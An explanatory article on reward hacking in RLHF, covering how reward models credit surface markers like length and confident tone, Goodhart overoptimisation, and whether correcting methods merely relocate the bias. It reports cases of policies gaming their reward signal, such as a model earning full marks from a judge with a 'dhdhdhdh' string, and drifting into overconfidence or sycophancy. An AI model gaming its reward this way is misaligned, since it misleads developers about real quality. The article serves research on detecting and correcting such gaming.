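# Whether models built to correct a reward signal end up crediting surface markers themselves

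## How reward signals come to credit surface markers, and why correction may start a regress

Developers usually finish training a language model with reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a large set of prompts, each answer gets a numerical reward, and an algorithm adjusts the model so that high-reward answers become more likely. The reward for a sum or a programming exercise can come from an answer key or a set of tests, but there is no key for a summary or a piece of advice, so developers have to build a substitute. The best-known substitute is a second model that predicts which answers people would prefer. Practitioners call this procedure reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

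Designers usually cannot directly measure the quality they want, called the true reward, so they train models on a substitute score, called the proxy reward. The proxy can give credit for surface markers, which are features that tend to accompany quality but do not constitute it. For example, good answers are often longer, better laid out and more confident in tone than bad ones, but an answer with all these features can still be false.

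When developers notice that a proxy reward credits surface markers, they tend to use another model to correct it, and they train that model on a proxy too. Some argue that this only moves the error into the correcting model. Whether that is right depends more on measurements than on logic.

### From comparisons to a score

A reward model is a language model that developers have given an output layer that produces a single number instead of text. They train it on annotators' choices between answers. For each comparison, an annotator reads a prompt and two answers and picks the better one.

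The standard link between the numbers and the choices is the Bradley-Terry model, a formula for paired comparisons from 1952. If s(A) and s(B) are the scores of two answers to the same prompt, then

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(s(B) − s(A)))

Equal scores give A a probability of 50%. A one-point lead gives A about 73%, and a two-point lead about 88%. Training adjusts the reward model until it assigns the highest probability it can to the annotators' choices.

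The formula uses only the difference between two scores, so adding ten points to every answer to a prompt changes nothing. It does not include the annotator's reasons, so picking an answer because it is correct leaves the same record as picking it because it is long. *Reward Bias Substitution* (Lamparth, Fein and colleagues, 2026) concludes that many different reward functions explain the same comparisons, that a larger sample does not settle which of them is right, and that a spurious feature can look exactly like one that matters.

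Suppose that annotators always choose the more informative of two answers, and that the more informative answer is also the longer one in 70% of pairs. A reward model that scored answers by word count alone would agree with the annotators 70% of the time. Real reward models pick up far more than word counts. But where informativeness is hard to detect and length is easy, giving some credit for length improves the fit, and nothing in the training procedure removes that credit.

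Annotators also introduce errors, because they choose what looks good to them. In a 2024 note quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's blog, Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, called the reward model "just a vibe check", a stand-in for what human raters seem to like. He wrote that a model trained on it for long learns to game it.

### Training against the score

The language model under training is the policy. Developers rarely let it chase the reward model's score without restraint. The usual quantity that it maximises is

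s(x, y) − c × log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

where x is the prompt, y the answer, π(y | x) the probability that the current policy gives to that answer, and π₀(y | x) the probability that the starting model gave to it. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the logarithm is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the policy has moved from its starting point. The second term is therefore known as the KL penalty, and c sets its price.

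*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) describes the problem that the penalty addresses. The reward model learned from answers that the starting model wrote, and as the policy moves away from that model, it produces answers unlike any in that data. The audit distribution is the fixed set of responses on which developers test a reward signal, and the policy-induced distribution is whatever the policy writes after training against that signal. A score can be accurate on the audit distribution and badly wrong on the policy-induced one.

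Best-of-n sampling is a simpler way to optimise against a score, because it does not train the policy. It draws n answers from the starting model and keeps the one with the highest score. This still applies optimisation pressure, and its KL divergence from the starting model is log n − (n − 1)/n. For n = 1,000, that is about 6 nats, the usual unit for KL divergence.

### The rise and fall of the true score

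Optimising hard against an imperfect proxy reward should eventually do harm. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effect in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They needed a true score at every point in the optimisation, and human labels were too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human labellers. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, and the researchers trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised policies against the proxies and tracked both the proxy and gold scores.

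The proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose at first, peaked, and then fell. The gold score followed d(α − β d) under best-of-n sampling and d(α − β log d) under reinforcement learning, where d is the square root of the KL divergence. α governs the early gains, and β governs how fast they turn into losses. Under the best-of-n formula, the gold score peaks at d = α/2β and returns to its starting value at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it then held on new data up to n = 60,000.

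The Goodhart gap is the difference between a trained policy's score under the proxy reward and its score under the true reward. Gao and colleagues traced the gap to several mechanisms, which correction affects differently.

Noise is the simplest way a proxy can differ from the true reward. If the proxy equals the true reward plus random error, selecting for a high proxy score partly selects for lucky errors. When the true reward and the error vary equally, on average half of any gain in the proxy is a gain in the true reward. Well-behaved noise of this sort makes the true gain smaller than the proxy gain, but it never makes the true reward fall.

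A marker can also correlate with quality because a third property causes both. Informative answers tend to be long, so the reward model credits length, and the policy then writes long answers that are no more informative. In Gao and colleagues' account, this behaves much like noise in that it wastes part of the optimization effort.

Explaining the fall itself takes something worse, and they attribute most of it to answers outside the reward model's training data. Perhaps longer answers were better throughout the range of lengths in that data. The reward model would then score longer answers higher without limit, even at lengths where extra words no longer add anything. They mention that very long answers to questions that called for short ones were a real problem in other experiments they ran.

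In their set-up, the KL penalty worked like early stopping. It kept the policy closer to its starting point, but at any given distance the gold score was no better than without the penalty. They warned that this finding might depend on their training settings. Larger proxy reward models and more comparisons helped, but with fewer than roughly 2,000 comparisons the reward models barely beat chance.

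This 2022 result came from models of the GPT-3 family, and later work broadly supports it. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning formula also fits methods that skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on comparisons. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias used a gold model of 70 billion parameters and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. They found that the attainable gain in true reward grows roughly as the square root of the smaller of log M and K, where M is the number of comparisons and K is the permitted KL divergence. Moving the policy further than the data can support doesn't increase true reward and may reduce it.

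Adding labels is a slow way to fix a reward model, because the number of comparisons enters the formula through a logarithm. Taken at face value, the formula implies that 500 times as many comparisons would raise the ceiling by only about 40%. Aouad and colleagues only selected among, or reweighted, answers from a fixed model, and they leave tests with trained policies and human preferences to future work.

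All these experiments measure the gap between the proxy and the labels, but not the gap between the labels and what people meant. Gao and colleagues acknowledged this limitation and gave the example of a robotic hand that learned from human feedback to look as though it was grasping a ball.

### The regress argument

A corrector is any model or procedure that developers add to repair a reward signal. It can be a debiasing step, which subtracts credit for a known marker. It can also be a verifier, which accepts or rejects an answer, usually by checking it against a reference answer or a set of tests. A third type is a judge, a language model that scores or compares answers. Some developers add a critic, a model that writes objections to an answer for a judge to read.

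The regress argument applies to all of them. Its premises are these:

1. Developers fit a corrector to some proxy for quality (human labels, a reference answer, the verdicts of an earlier model), because the true reward is not available to fit it to.
2. That proxy has surface markers of its own, and the corrector gives them some credit.
3. A policy that trains long enough against the corrected reward comes to produce those markers.

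The conclusion is that correction only moves the error. A second corrector, brought in to repair the first, falls under the same premises.

People who train models often report versions of this. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025, Karpathy said that anyone who trains against a language-model judge is "almost guaranteed" to find inputs that fool it, so ten or twenty steps of training may work where a hundred or a thousand will not. His example was a run on mathematics problems in which the reward suddenly jumped to perfect. The solutions began sensibly but then turned into "dhdhdhdh". The string was unlike anything in the judge's training data, and the judge gave it full marks.

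Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) report a similar problem at Google DeepMind in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. When they trained a Gemini model on mathematics against a weaker judge, the judge's approval kept rising while the accuracy of the answers peaked and then declined. In a blog post under the same title, Brown-Cohen and Kenton generalise from this result, hypothesising that strong optimisation will find and exploit flaws in "any fixed provider of reward, no matter how intelligent", unless developers add something to the optimisation process that prevents it. They suggest adding a debating opponent, which in the experiments recovered about 45% of the accuracy lost by using a judge in place of true answers. The hypothesis therefore supports the third premise for a judge that never changes and has no such addition.

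Lamparth and colleagues come closest to explicitly describing a regress. They argue that developers cannot specify a learned reward all at once, so they refine it in rounds, and each round that nobody has properly checked may "relocate a bias that the next round inherits as its target". In their own experiment, a penalty on length shortened the answers but left the policy overconfident and less accurate on open-ended questions. They too think the problem is tractable, provided developers test on the answers the policy writes after the correction.

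The strongest version of the regress argument comes from computability theory. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (2026) addresses the old question of who verifies the verifier, which the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy called the "verifier regress" in 2017. By Rice's theorem, no general procedure can decide non-trivial questions about what programs do. The paper uses this to argue that a supervisor strong enough to see every violation is too strong for anyone to certify, and so is the supervisor above it. *Grading the Graders* (2026) starts from the same worry ("Every judge needs a judge") but concludes that a particular chain of judges can end wherever it reaches something that a machine can decide outright, such as whether a set of numbers solves an equation, or something fixed by definition or convention.

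### Three claims that the argument runs together

The premises say that flaws exist and that optimisation reaches them. They say nothing about how large the flaws are, and without sizes the conclusion does not follow. At least three different claims travel under the name of the regress:

(a) Every corrector has some error.

(b) Correction moves the Goodhart gap from one marker to another without shrinking it.

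(c) No series of corrections brings the gap near zero.

Almost everyone accepts that every corrector has some error, but that alone settles very little. Spell-checkers make errors, and a text is still usually better for having gone through one. The claim that correction never shrinks the gap is much stronger. If it were true, a series of corrections would also fail to close the gap. But a series could stall well short of closing it even if each of the early corrections helped a good deal.

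Karpathy's remarks show how easily the claims are confused. He told Patel that when developers add "dhdhdhdh" to the judge's training data with a score of zero, they get a new judge, and "it still has adversarial examples", infinitely many of them. That is the claim that every corrector has some error. He added that such examples would probably become harder to find after a few rounds, though he was not certain. If he is right, each round reduces what the policy can exploit in practice, and correction does more than move the gap.

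Lamparth and colleagues show that a correction can relocate a bias with a net loss, but their classification of outcomes also includes successful corrections. Their evidence therefore bears on how often claim (b) holds, without establishing that it always does. Even if every step is sound, the argument from Rice's theorem would only rule out certifying, by proof, that a fully general system will never fail. That limit applies equally to a reward signal with a tiny gap and one with an enormous gap, so the theorem does not show which of the two a developer will end up with.

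### A toy recurrence

A small piece of arithmetic keeps the claims apart. It is an illustration and describes no real system. Let the Goodhart gap be a number, measured each time after a policy has trained against the latest version of the reward, and let each correction change it by the rule

gap_next = r × gap + e

Here r is the share of the old gap that remains after the correction, including any part that moves to another marker. The term e is new error that the corrector introduces and the policy learns to exploit.

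| r | e | Gap at the start and after each of three corrections | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.40, 0.25, 0.175, 0.1375 | settles at 0.10 |
| 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.40, 0.21, 0.115, 0.0675 | settles at 0.02 |
| 0.9 | 0.05 | 0.40, 0.41, 0.419, 0.427 | settles at 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.05 | 0.40, 0.45, 0.50, 0.55 | grows without limit |

As long as r is below 1, the gap settles at e / (1 − r). In every row e is above zero, meaning the corrector adds some error, yet the outcomes range from a gap of 0.02 to one that never stops growing. In the row with r = 0.9, each correction removes a tenth of the old gap, but the total still rises because the corrector adds more than it removes. For the same reason, a corrector that improves a poor reward signal can worsen a good one. In the first row, for example, a gap that starts at 0.05 becomes 0.075.

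In practice, r and e will not stay constant. Both should depend on how hard the policy optimises and on whether it can learn to trigger the new errors. However, there is some evidence on what repeated correction does in a favourable case, where every round has fresh labels from the gold standard.

Gao and colleagues worked out what their formula implies if developers split the same total distance d into k rounds and retrain the reward model before each. If α and β stay the same throughout, the final gold score improves by β × d × log k, so going from one round to two helps as much as going from two to four. The whole improvement comes from reducing the β term, which represents the damage done by answers unlike those the reward model was trained on. The loss in α, from noise and from markers that share a cause with quality, stays the same. Retraining should therefore teach a reward model to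 give a low score to a 3,000-word answer to a simple question, but it may leave in place the modest, steady credit for length that comes from informative answers being longer.

Wolf and colleagues ran four such rounds on a policy of 410 million parameters, with a gold model of 7 billion parameters labelling the newest policy's answers each time. In the first round, the gold score collapsed below zero once the policy had moved about 200 nats from its start. By the fourth, it stayed positive even at large distances, and the gap between proxy and gold had narrowed, most of all when the reward model trained on the labels from all rounds. After the third round the gains were small for most variants, and every variant still showed some overoptimisation. In the terms of the recurrence, that looks like an r well below 1 and an e above zero. This counts against the claim that correction never shrinks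 the gap, at least for small models with a gold standard available.

A debiased reward model, verifier, judge or critic normally doesn't receive new ground-truth labels. Its developers fit it once, to labels or to another model's judgments, and then train a policy against it. For each type of corrector, experiments can estimate how much of the original gap between reward and quality remains and how much new error the policy finds to exploit. The dispute over the regress is about how large these two quantities are.

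## Removing one marker from a reward model

Developers who find that a reward model favours long answers can try to remove the credit for length without changing the rest of the score. They have worked on length more than on any other marker, partly because it is easy to measure. Their methods range from a one-line penalty to a redesigned training procedure. Some have worked well, but others have produced reward models that penalise answers for being long.

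### Measuring the credit for a marker

The simplest test for length bias is the correlation between an answer's score and its length. This mixes credit for quality with credit for length, because good answers tend to be longer. Even a reward model that ignored length would usually score longer answers higher.

Lamparth and colleagues use a more precise quantity, linear reliance. They choose a list of features, measure them on every response in the audit distribution, and find the weighted sum of features that comes closest to the reward model's score. The weights are

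g = (E[ΦΦᵀ])⁻¹ E[Φs]

where Φ is the list of feature values for a response, s is the reward model's score, and E is the average over the audit distribution. This is ordinary least-squares regression. The reliance on length is the extra score that goes with extra length when the other features on the list stay the same.

A single-axis correction is any change to the reward that shrinks the reliance on one chosen feature. The standard version subtracts the measured credit:

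s′(x, y) = s(x, y) − gᵢ φᵢ(x, y)

Here φᵢ is the chosen feature and gᵢ is the reliance on it. On the audit distribution, the subtraction sets that reliance to zero and leaves the reliance on every other listed feature unchanged. If the chosen feature is length, a developer who then tests for reliance on length using the same responses will find none. But the policy responds to the whole corrected score, and when one feature changes, the features that tend to occur with it change too. Lamparth and colleagues prove that, for this reason, no score computed only on the audit distribution can distinguish a helpful correction from a harmful one.

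### A worked example with three features

Suppose that answers differ in quality, length and confidence of tone, and that each feature has a variance of 1 among the starting policy's answers. Quality and length have a correlation of 0.3, so longer answers are somewhat better. Length and confidence have a correlation of −0.5, because hedges and qualifications take up words. Quality and confidence are uncorrelated. The reward model's score is

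1 × quality + 0.8 × length + 0.3 × confidence

The true reward is quality alone, so all the credit for length and confidence is undeserved.

If the features follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), the best policy under a KL penalty has a simple form. Its answers keep the same spread and correlations, and the average of each feature shifts by the covariance matrix times the reward weights, divided by the KL coefficient. With a coefficient of 1, the shifts are:

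- quality: 1 + 0.3 × 0.8 = 1.24
- length: 0.8 + 0.3 × 1 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.95
- confidence: 0.3 − 0.5 × 0.8 = −0.10

The answers get better and much longer. They also get slightly less confident, even though the reward model gives credit for confidence, because the larger credit for length favours answers that hedge.

Setting the length weight to 0 reduces the rise in length from 0.95 to 0.15, but it also makes confidence rise by 0.30 instead of falling by 0.10. The reward model credits confidence as much as before, but the pressure towards length no longer offsets that credit. Quality rises by 1.00 instead of 1.24, because longer answers were also somewhat better.

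Part of the loss in quality that makes this trade look harmful arises because the policy moves less far from its starting point. Removing a term makes the reward smaller while the KL penalty stays the same size, so in this example the policy's KL divergence drops from about 0.99 nats to 0.55. Lamparth and colleagues describe this and recommend rescaling the corrected reward to separate this effect from that of removing the marker. The last column of the table scales each reward so that the policy moves exactly as far as it did before the correction.

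| Length weight | Shift in quality | Shift in length | Shift in confidence | Shift in quality at equal KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 (uncorrected) | 1.24 | 0.95 | −0.10 | 1.24 |
| 0 (all length credit removed) | 1.00 | 0.15 | 0.30 | 1.34 |
| −0.4 (too much removed) | 0.88 | −0.25 | 0.50 | 1.16 |

At equal KL divergence, removing the length credit improves quality from 1.24 to 1.34. Removing it therefore harms or helps depending on whether the developer also adjusts the KL coefficient. Confidence still rises, and rescaling makes the rise larger (0.40).

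The last row shows overcorrection, which lowers the true reward by penalising a marker by more than its undeserved credit. A developer could easily get the −0.4 by mistake, because nobody can measure quality directly and the regression may be run on length and confidence alone. The regression then assigns some of quality's credit to length, giving length a weight of 1.2 instead of 0.8. Subtracting 1.2 leaves a penalty of 0.4 on every unit of length, and quality ends up below its uncorrected level even after rescaling.

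Aiming for zero correlation between score and length would also be a mistake. In the example, the correlation is 0.68 before the correction and 0.14 after all the length credit is removed. Reducing it to zero would require a length weight of −0.15. But at equal KL divergence, quality is highest when the length weight is about 0.19, because a little undeserved credit for length counteracts the undeserved credit for confidence.

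The direction of the side effect depends on whether the two markers are positively or negatively correlated. Removing credit for length raised confidence only because longer answers were less confident. If two markers usually occur together, as length and bulleted lists might, removing credit for one also reduces the other. Lamparth and colleagues count any change in a second marker as redirection, which would include this welcome reduction.

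### A length penalty in training

The crudest correction subtracts a fixed amount from the reward for every token (a word or piece of a word) in the answer. The developer picks the amount without measuring how much credit the reward model gives for length.

Lamparth and colleagues tested such a penalty on Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a model with about 3 billion parameters. They trained it for 600 steps with GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a reinforcement-learning algorithm that compares each answer with others to the same prompt. The reward was

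s(x, y) − λ × (number of tokens) / 100

where s came from Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, one of the strongest open reward models. They set λ to 0, 4 or 8 and ran the training four times at each setting with different random seeds.

| Measure | No penalty (λ = 0) | Strongest penalty (λ = 8) |
|---|---|---|
| Average answer length, in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
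| AUROC of stated confidence | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA | 0.56 | 0.41 |

AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has a higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 means the stated confidence is uninformative. TriviaQA is a set of factual questions the model answers in its own words. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, did not change. The rate at which the model gave in to user pressure did not change by a statistically significant amount either.

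In the runs without a penalty, stated confidence and accuracy stayed at the starting model's level, so the penalty caused the damage, not reinforcement learning alone. Lamparth and colleagues classify the result as harmful bias substitution, in which the policy exploits another marker and the true reward falls. They attribute this to the length penalty discouraging hedging and to reward models treating unhedged answers as confident. The worked example has the same negative correlation between length and confidence.

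However, the experiment does not separate the effects of higher confidence from those of brevity. Shorter answers may have been less accurate simply because they left the model less room to reason. The experiment also covers only one small policy trained against one reward model.

Li, Cheng and colleagues (2025) found more mixed results when they tested a plain length penalty as a comparison in *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance*. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, accuracy fell from 84% to 76% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, and from 72% to 65% on MMLU, but rose from 33% to 47% on TriviaQA. This is almost the reverse of what Lamparth and colleagues found. The average over nine benchmarks fell by 1.5 points on that model and rose by 0.9 on another. If their formula counts length in tokens, their penalty was 40 to 80 times milder per token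 than Lamparth and colleagues' penalty, though this comparison is loose because reward models use different scales. A length penalty can clearly do damage, but these two experiments give little basis for predicting where.

Correlations between other pairs of markers are a poor guide too. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers from eight models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be in the wrong. Answers that sided with the poster were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after controlling for the model and the prompt. Their training runs showed no reliable sign that a length penalty makes a policy more sycophantic, even though this correlation suggests it would.

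Computer vision researchers met the same problem earlier. *A Whac-A-Mole Dilemma* (2023), by Zhiheng Li and co-workers, reported that image classifiers often depend on several shortcuts at once, and that methods for suppressing one shortcut can increase their dependence on another. That shift happened while the corrected classifier was being trained, with no policy optimising against it. Correcting a reward model for one marker instead leaves its reliance on other markers unchanged, and the shift appears when the policy responds.

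### Removing length inside the reward model

A penalty adjusts the finished score, whereas ODIN, published by Lichang Chen and co-workers in 2024, tries to separate length from quality while the reward model is still learning. It gives the reward model two output layers, or heads, on top of the same network. Training pushes one head to track length and the other to be uncorrelated with it, while the two together must predict the annotators' choices. The developers then discard the length head and train the policy on the other one. Li and colleagues point out that ODIN measures the link with length by Pearson correlation, which captures only straight-line relationships.

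ODIN requires a new round of reward-model training. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, offer a correction for reward models that already exist. Just before it outputs a score, a reward model represents the whole prompt and answer as a long list of numbers, h. The researchers collect these lists for two groups of answers that differ in the marker, for example verbose and concise correct answers to the same questions. They subtract one group's average from the other's and scale the result to length one. This gives a direction, p, that stands for verbosity. They then remove it:

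h′ = h − α (p · h) p

With α = 1, the new list contains nothing along the direction p. If the output layer is linear, as it is in a standard reward model, the score was w · h for some list of weights w, and it becomes

w · h − α (w · p)(p · h)

The term p · h measures how verbose the answer is, and w · p is the credit the reward model gives to that measure. The method is another single-axis correction, with a learned measure of verbosity in place of a word count. It needs little labelled data and makes no assumption about how the score depends on word count. But p also captures any other difference between the two groups, so the examples have to be well matched.

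### Reward models that penalise length

Fein and colleagues tested five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 family, whose models are trained the same way but start from different base models. One came from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth was an older model built on DeBERTa, a smaller type of language model.

The test used a set of GSM8K problems, each with a correct answer of about 171 words on average, an incorrect answer of similar length, and a padded version of the correct answer that averaged 477 words. An unbiased reward model should prefer the correct answer to the incorrect one equally often with or without padding, but none of the five models did. The DeBERTa model could barely tell correct from incorrect answers of ordinary length, but it usually picked the correct one when it was padded. Several of the newer models had the opposite fault and often preferred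 a concise wrong answer to a verbose right one.

The developers of these newer reward models had curated their training data to remove the preference for long answers. Fein and colleagues conclude that such efforts can introduce the opposite bias. In this case, the developers overcorrected before anyone added a penalty.

It also complicates the GRPO experiment, which used one of the Skywork reward models that Fein and colleagues put in the overcorrected group. The length penalty may therefore have been added to a reward model that already penalised verbosity, at least in mathematics. If so, some of the lost accuracy came from penalising length too much, and a better-measured correction might have done less harm.

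Raw correlations would have hidden the same Skywork model's penalty on verbosity. On RewardBench2, a broad test of reward models, its scores have a positive correlation with length of 0.27, which is compatible with a penalty because better answers are often longer. Removing the verbosity direction restored some of the credit that long answers had lost, raising the correlation to 0.31. For the DeBERTa model, the same method cut the correlation from 0.61 to 0.07. In the mathematics test, it narrowed the gap between concise and verbose answers for both kinds of model without lowering accuracy, so it worked whether a model gave length too much credit or too little.

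### Which markers a projection can remove

Fein and colleagues tried to remove several markers, including length. All five reward models gave hedged answers lower scores. Their accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when a correct answer began with an expression of doubt, and they also scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated flatly than when it was stated with doubt.

Removing the hedging direction reduced this bias in every model. After the correction, a reward model still scored the direct version higher when it could identify the right answer, but scored the hedged version higher when it could not. The correction had removed most of the blanket preference for confidence without destroying the reward model's information about whether an answer was right.

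Four of the reward models also favoured particular positions in a list of options, while the DeBERTa model strongly favoured the last. The deviations ranged from 2% to 28%, depending on the model and position. Projection partly corrected this, significantly reducing the variation for three of the five models.

A further test, which varied the strength of the removal (α), shows that a correction can easily go too far. The researchers added a statement of low, medium or high confidence to correct answers and recorded which one each reward model preferred. They then calculated the correlation between that preference and whether the reward model could pick out the right answer. A higher correlation means that the preference for confidence carries more real information.

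| Reward model | No correction | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | α = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.182 | 0.328 | 0.386 | 0.008 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.068 | 0.069 | 0.146 | 0.000 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 0.271 | 0.332 | 0.102 | 0.055 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.350 | 0.353 | 0.129 | −0.005 |
| DeBERTa | 0.001 | 0.008 | 0.035 | 0.037 |

Full removal doubled the correlation for the first Skywork model but destroyed most of the information for the two Llama-based models, where half-strength removal preserved or increased it. At α = 1.5, almost no information remained in any of the newer models. The right amount of correction therefore differs between reward models, and a developer can find it only with examples where the right answer is known.

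Sycophancy was harder to remove. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a user's suggested answer to the prompt. When the suggestion was wrong, the reward models still scored agreement higher in 24% to 63% of cases. They could not find a projection that reduced this without side effects, such as lower scores for agreeing with users who were right. The reward model represents agreement with a correct user and agreement with a mistaken one in much the same way.

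The researchers put model style in the same difficult group. Reward models tend to give slightly higher or lower scores to text that resembles the output of particular language models. The correlations averaged only about 0.1, but for individual language models they reached 0.2 to 0.4, positive or negative. The researchers argue that this resemblance is tied to an answer's content and has several sources, so no single direction captures it.

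The corrections that worked did little harm to general performance. Average accuracy on RewardBench2 fell from 70.1% to 69.3% after the length, position and combined corrections, and did not change after the hedging correction. The test behind the claim of no significant loss allowed a generous drop of up to five points, but the observed drop was only 0.8 points.

The more important evidence comes from a test in which Fein and colleagues generated 64 answers to each prompt and had the corrected reward models choose the best. Among answers to the same prompt, the average strength of the correlation between score and length fell from 0.10 to 0.04 on 512 general prompts, and the length-adjusted win rate improved for four of the five reward models. On mathematics problems, the correlation fell from 0.076 to 0.007 and the accuracy of the chosen answers rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. A re-test by Lamparth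 and colleagues, which shares several researchers with the original, also found an improvement for four of the five. These gains are real but modest. Choosing the best of 64 answers also applies only about 3.2 nats of optimisation pressure, and training can move a policy much further.

### Training methods that do not name a marker

Penalties and projections work only on markers that someone has already noticed. Language models can help find more, for instance by rewriting answers so that only one feature changes. Some researchers have tried to build reward models that ignore irrelevant features in general.

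Duan, Rong and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling*, compute the score as

s = θ · Φ

The list θ records how strongly each of many learned factors is present in a particular answer, and Φ records how much each factor counts across all answers. Neither list can contain negative numbers. Training starts from the assumption that most entries in both are close to zero, so a factor needs consistent support from the data to keep its weight, and the researchers hope that markers will not get this support.

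Whether that hope is justified depends on how many comparisons in the data the marker helps to explain. A marker that helps to explain only a few should lose its weight, but length may explain enough of them to keep its weight.

Duan and colleagues' reward model showed much less correlation between score and length than a standard one, but it still usually scored the worse answer higher. They tested both models on the hard subset of RM-Bench, where the rejected answer in each pair is deliberately longer and better formatted. The correlation was 0.488 for the standard model and 0.123 for theirs. The standard model chose correctly in 33.6% of pairs, and the averages they report imply about 36% for the new one, compared with the 50% expected from random choice.

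They also trained two policies, using a larger reward model than the one in the correlation test. Averaged over the eight benchmarks they list, accuracy rose by about 7.5 points for the first policy and 0.2 for the second. Two-thirds of the larger gain came from TriviaQA. In a blind comparison on 50 prompts, two experts preferred the first policy's answers 51% of the time and its starting model's answers 31% of the time. That is a good sign for the training as a whole, but it does not isolate the benefit of the debiasing, because the policy was compared with its starting model and not with a model trained on an ordinary reward.

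InfoRM, an earlier method, also targets no specific marker. It compresses the reward model's internal representation to try to discard irrelevant details. Li and colleagues object that this doesn't guarantee the removal of any particular bias. In their tests, policies trained with InfoRM did no better on average than the baseline.

Their alternative, called DIR, does name the marker, although it makes no assumption about how the marker affects the score. It maximises

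I(preference; prompt and answers) − λ × I(preference; marker)

where I is mutual information, a measure of how much one quantity reveals about another that also picks up relationships that are not straight lines. In practice, a small classifier tries to guess from the reward model's internal representation which of two answers is longer. The reward model learns to predict the annotators' choices while making that guess as hard as possible.

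On RM-Bench, DIR lowered the correlation between score and length only from 0.533 to 0.468, but the policies still improved. Average accuracy over nine benchmarks rose from 62.8% to 66.2% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and from 55.7% to 59.3% for a second model. The first policy's answers were also shorter than the baseline's (679 tokens against 754), and a language-model judge preferred them 54% of the time. Li and colleagues did not measure whether the policies became more confident, so some substitution could still have happened, but any substitution did not prevent a net gain on these benchmarks. Together with the results of Duan and colleagues, this suggests that the size of the drop in correlation poorly predicts how much a policy will benefit.

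DIR was most successful against markers that the researchers had planted themselves. They added false preferences to a training set of about 72,000 pairs, so that 0.7% of the pairs favoured bold text and 1.4% favoured lists for no reason. This made a standard reward model prefer bold text 89% of the time and lists 92.5% of the time. With DIR the figures were 51% and 52%, close to the ideal of 50%, and accuracy improved in three of the four categories of a general benchmark. Deleting the false examples also brought the figures close to 50%, but accuracy fell in all four categories.

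DIR also reduced a form of sycophancy. Li and colleagues had inserted the sentence "Yes, you are right." into 40% of their training data, mostly in the preferred answers. When they later added the sentence to worse answers, a standard reward model identified the better answer 82.6% of the time, and the DIR model 88.6%. This is a much easier problem than the one Fein and colleagues posed, so the result need not contradict the finding that sycophancy resists correction. A reward model can learn to ignore a fixed sentence without losing anything, because the sentence can be present or absent whatever the rest of the answer says, but to ignore undeserved agreement it has to distinguish cases where the user is right from cases where the user is wrong.

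## Testing whether a marker was removed or only replaced

Developers usually test a correction by rescoring a fixed set of answers. They count it as a success if the corrected reward model no longer favours long answers, or if it picks the better answer of each pair more often. But their goal is a better policy, and the results of Li and colleagues and of Duan and colleagues suggest that these scores can be a poor proxy for that.

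### Why a correction passes its own test

Subtracting the credit measured for length guarantees that a second regression on the same audit answers will show no credit for length, whether or not the credit was deserved.

Reward-model benchmarks typically contain answers from many language models, each with its own patterns. One model's longer answers may contain more hedging, while another's may contain more bulleted lists. A policy trained against the corrected reward writes answers that differ from those in the benchmark. Lamparth and colleagues call this mismatch between the answers developers measure and the answers training produces the measurement-versus-optimization gap.

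Repeating the regression on the policy's own answers does not always reveal that one marker has replaced another. If the score is exactly a weighted sum of the listed markers, the regression recovers the same weights from any varied set of answers, so once the credit for length is removed, the regression finds none in any of those sets. Yet in the worked example with quality, length and confidence, removing that credit raised average confidence from −0.10 to 0.30. A developer has to check how much of each marker the policy's answers contain, as well as how much credit the score gives it.

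The audit answers can also change the correction. Lamparth and colleagues simulated a reward whose credit for one marker falls at low levels and rises at higher ones. A straight line fitted to answers around the starting policy's average sloped upwards, so the correction subtracted credit for the marker. A line fitted to answers 1.5 standard deviations lower sloped downwards, so the correction added credit. Only the audit answers differed, but the first correction lowered the true reward by 0.10 and the second raised it by 0.14.

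### The outcome table

To classify a correction, Lamparth and colleagues compare the best policy under the original reward with the best policy under the corrected reward, using the same starting point and KL coefficient for both. They look at the change in average true reward and at the drift in untargeted markers, meaning any change in the average level of a spurious marker that the correction did not target.

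| Change in true reward | No drift in untargeted markers | Drift in at least one untargeted marker |
|---|---|---|
| Rises | Success | Contaminated success |
| Stays the same | No effect | Neutral bias substitution |
| Falls | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

When a correction improves a policy but also teaches it a new habit, a developer who measures only quality will miss the habit. A later correction may have to deal with it, but the policy is still better than it would have been without the first correction, so this outcome counts in favour of correction in the regress argument.

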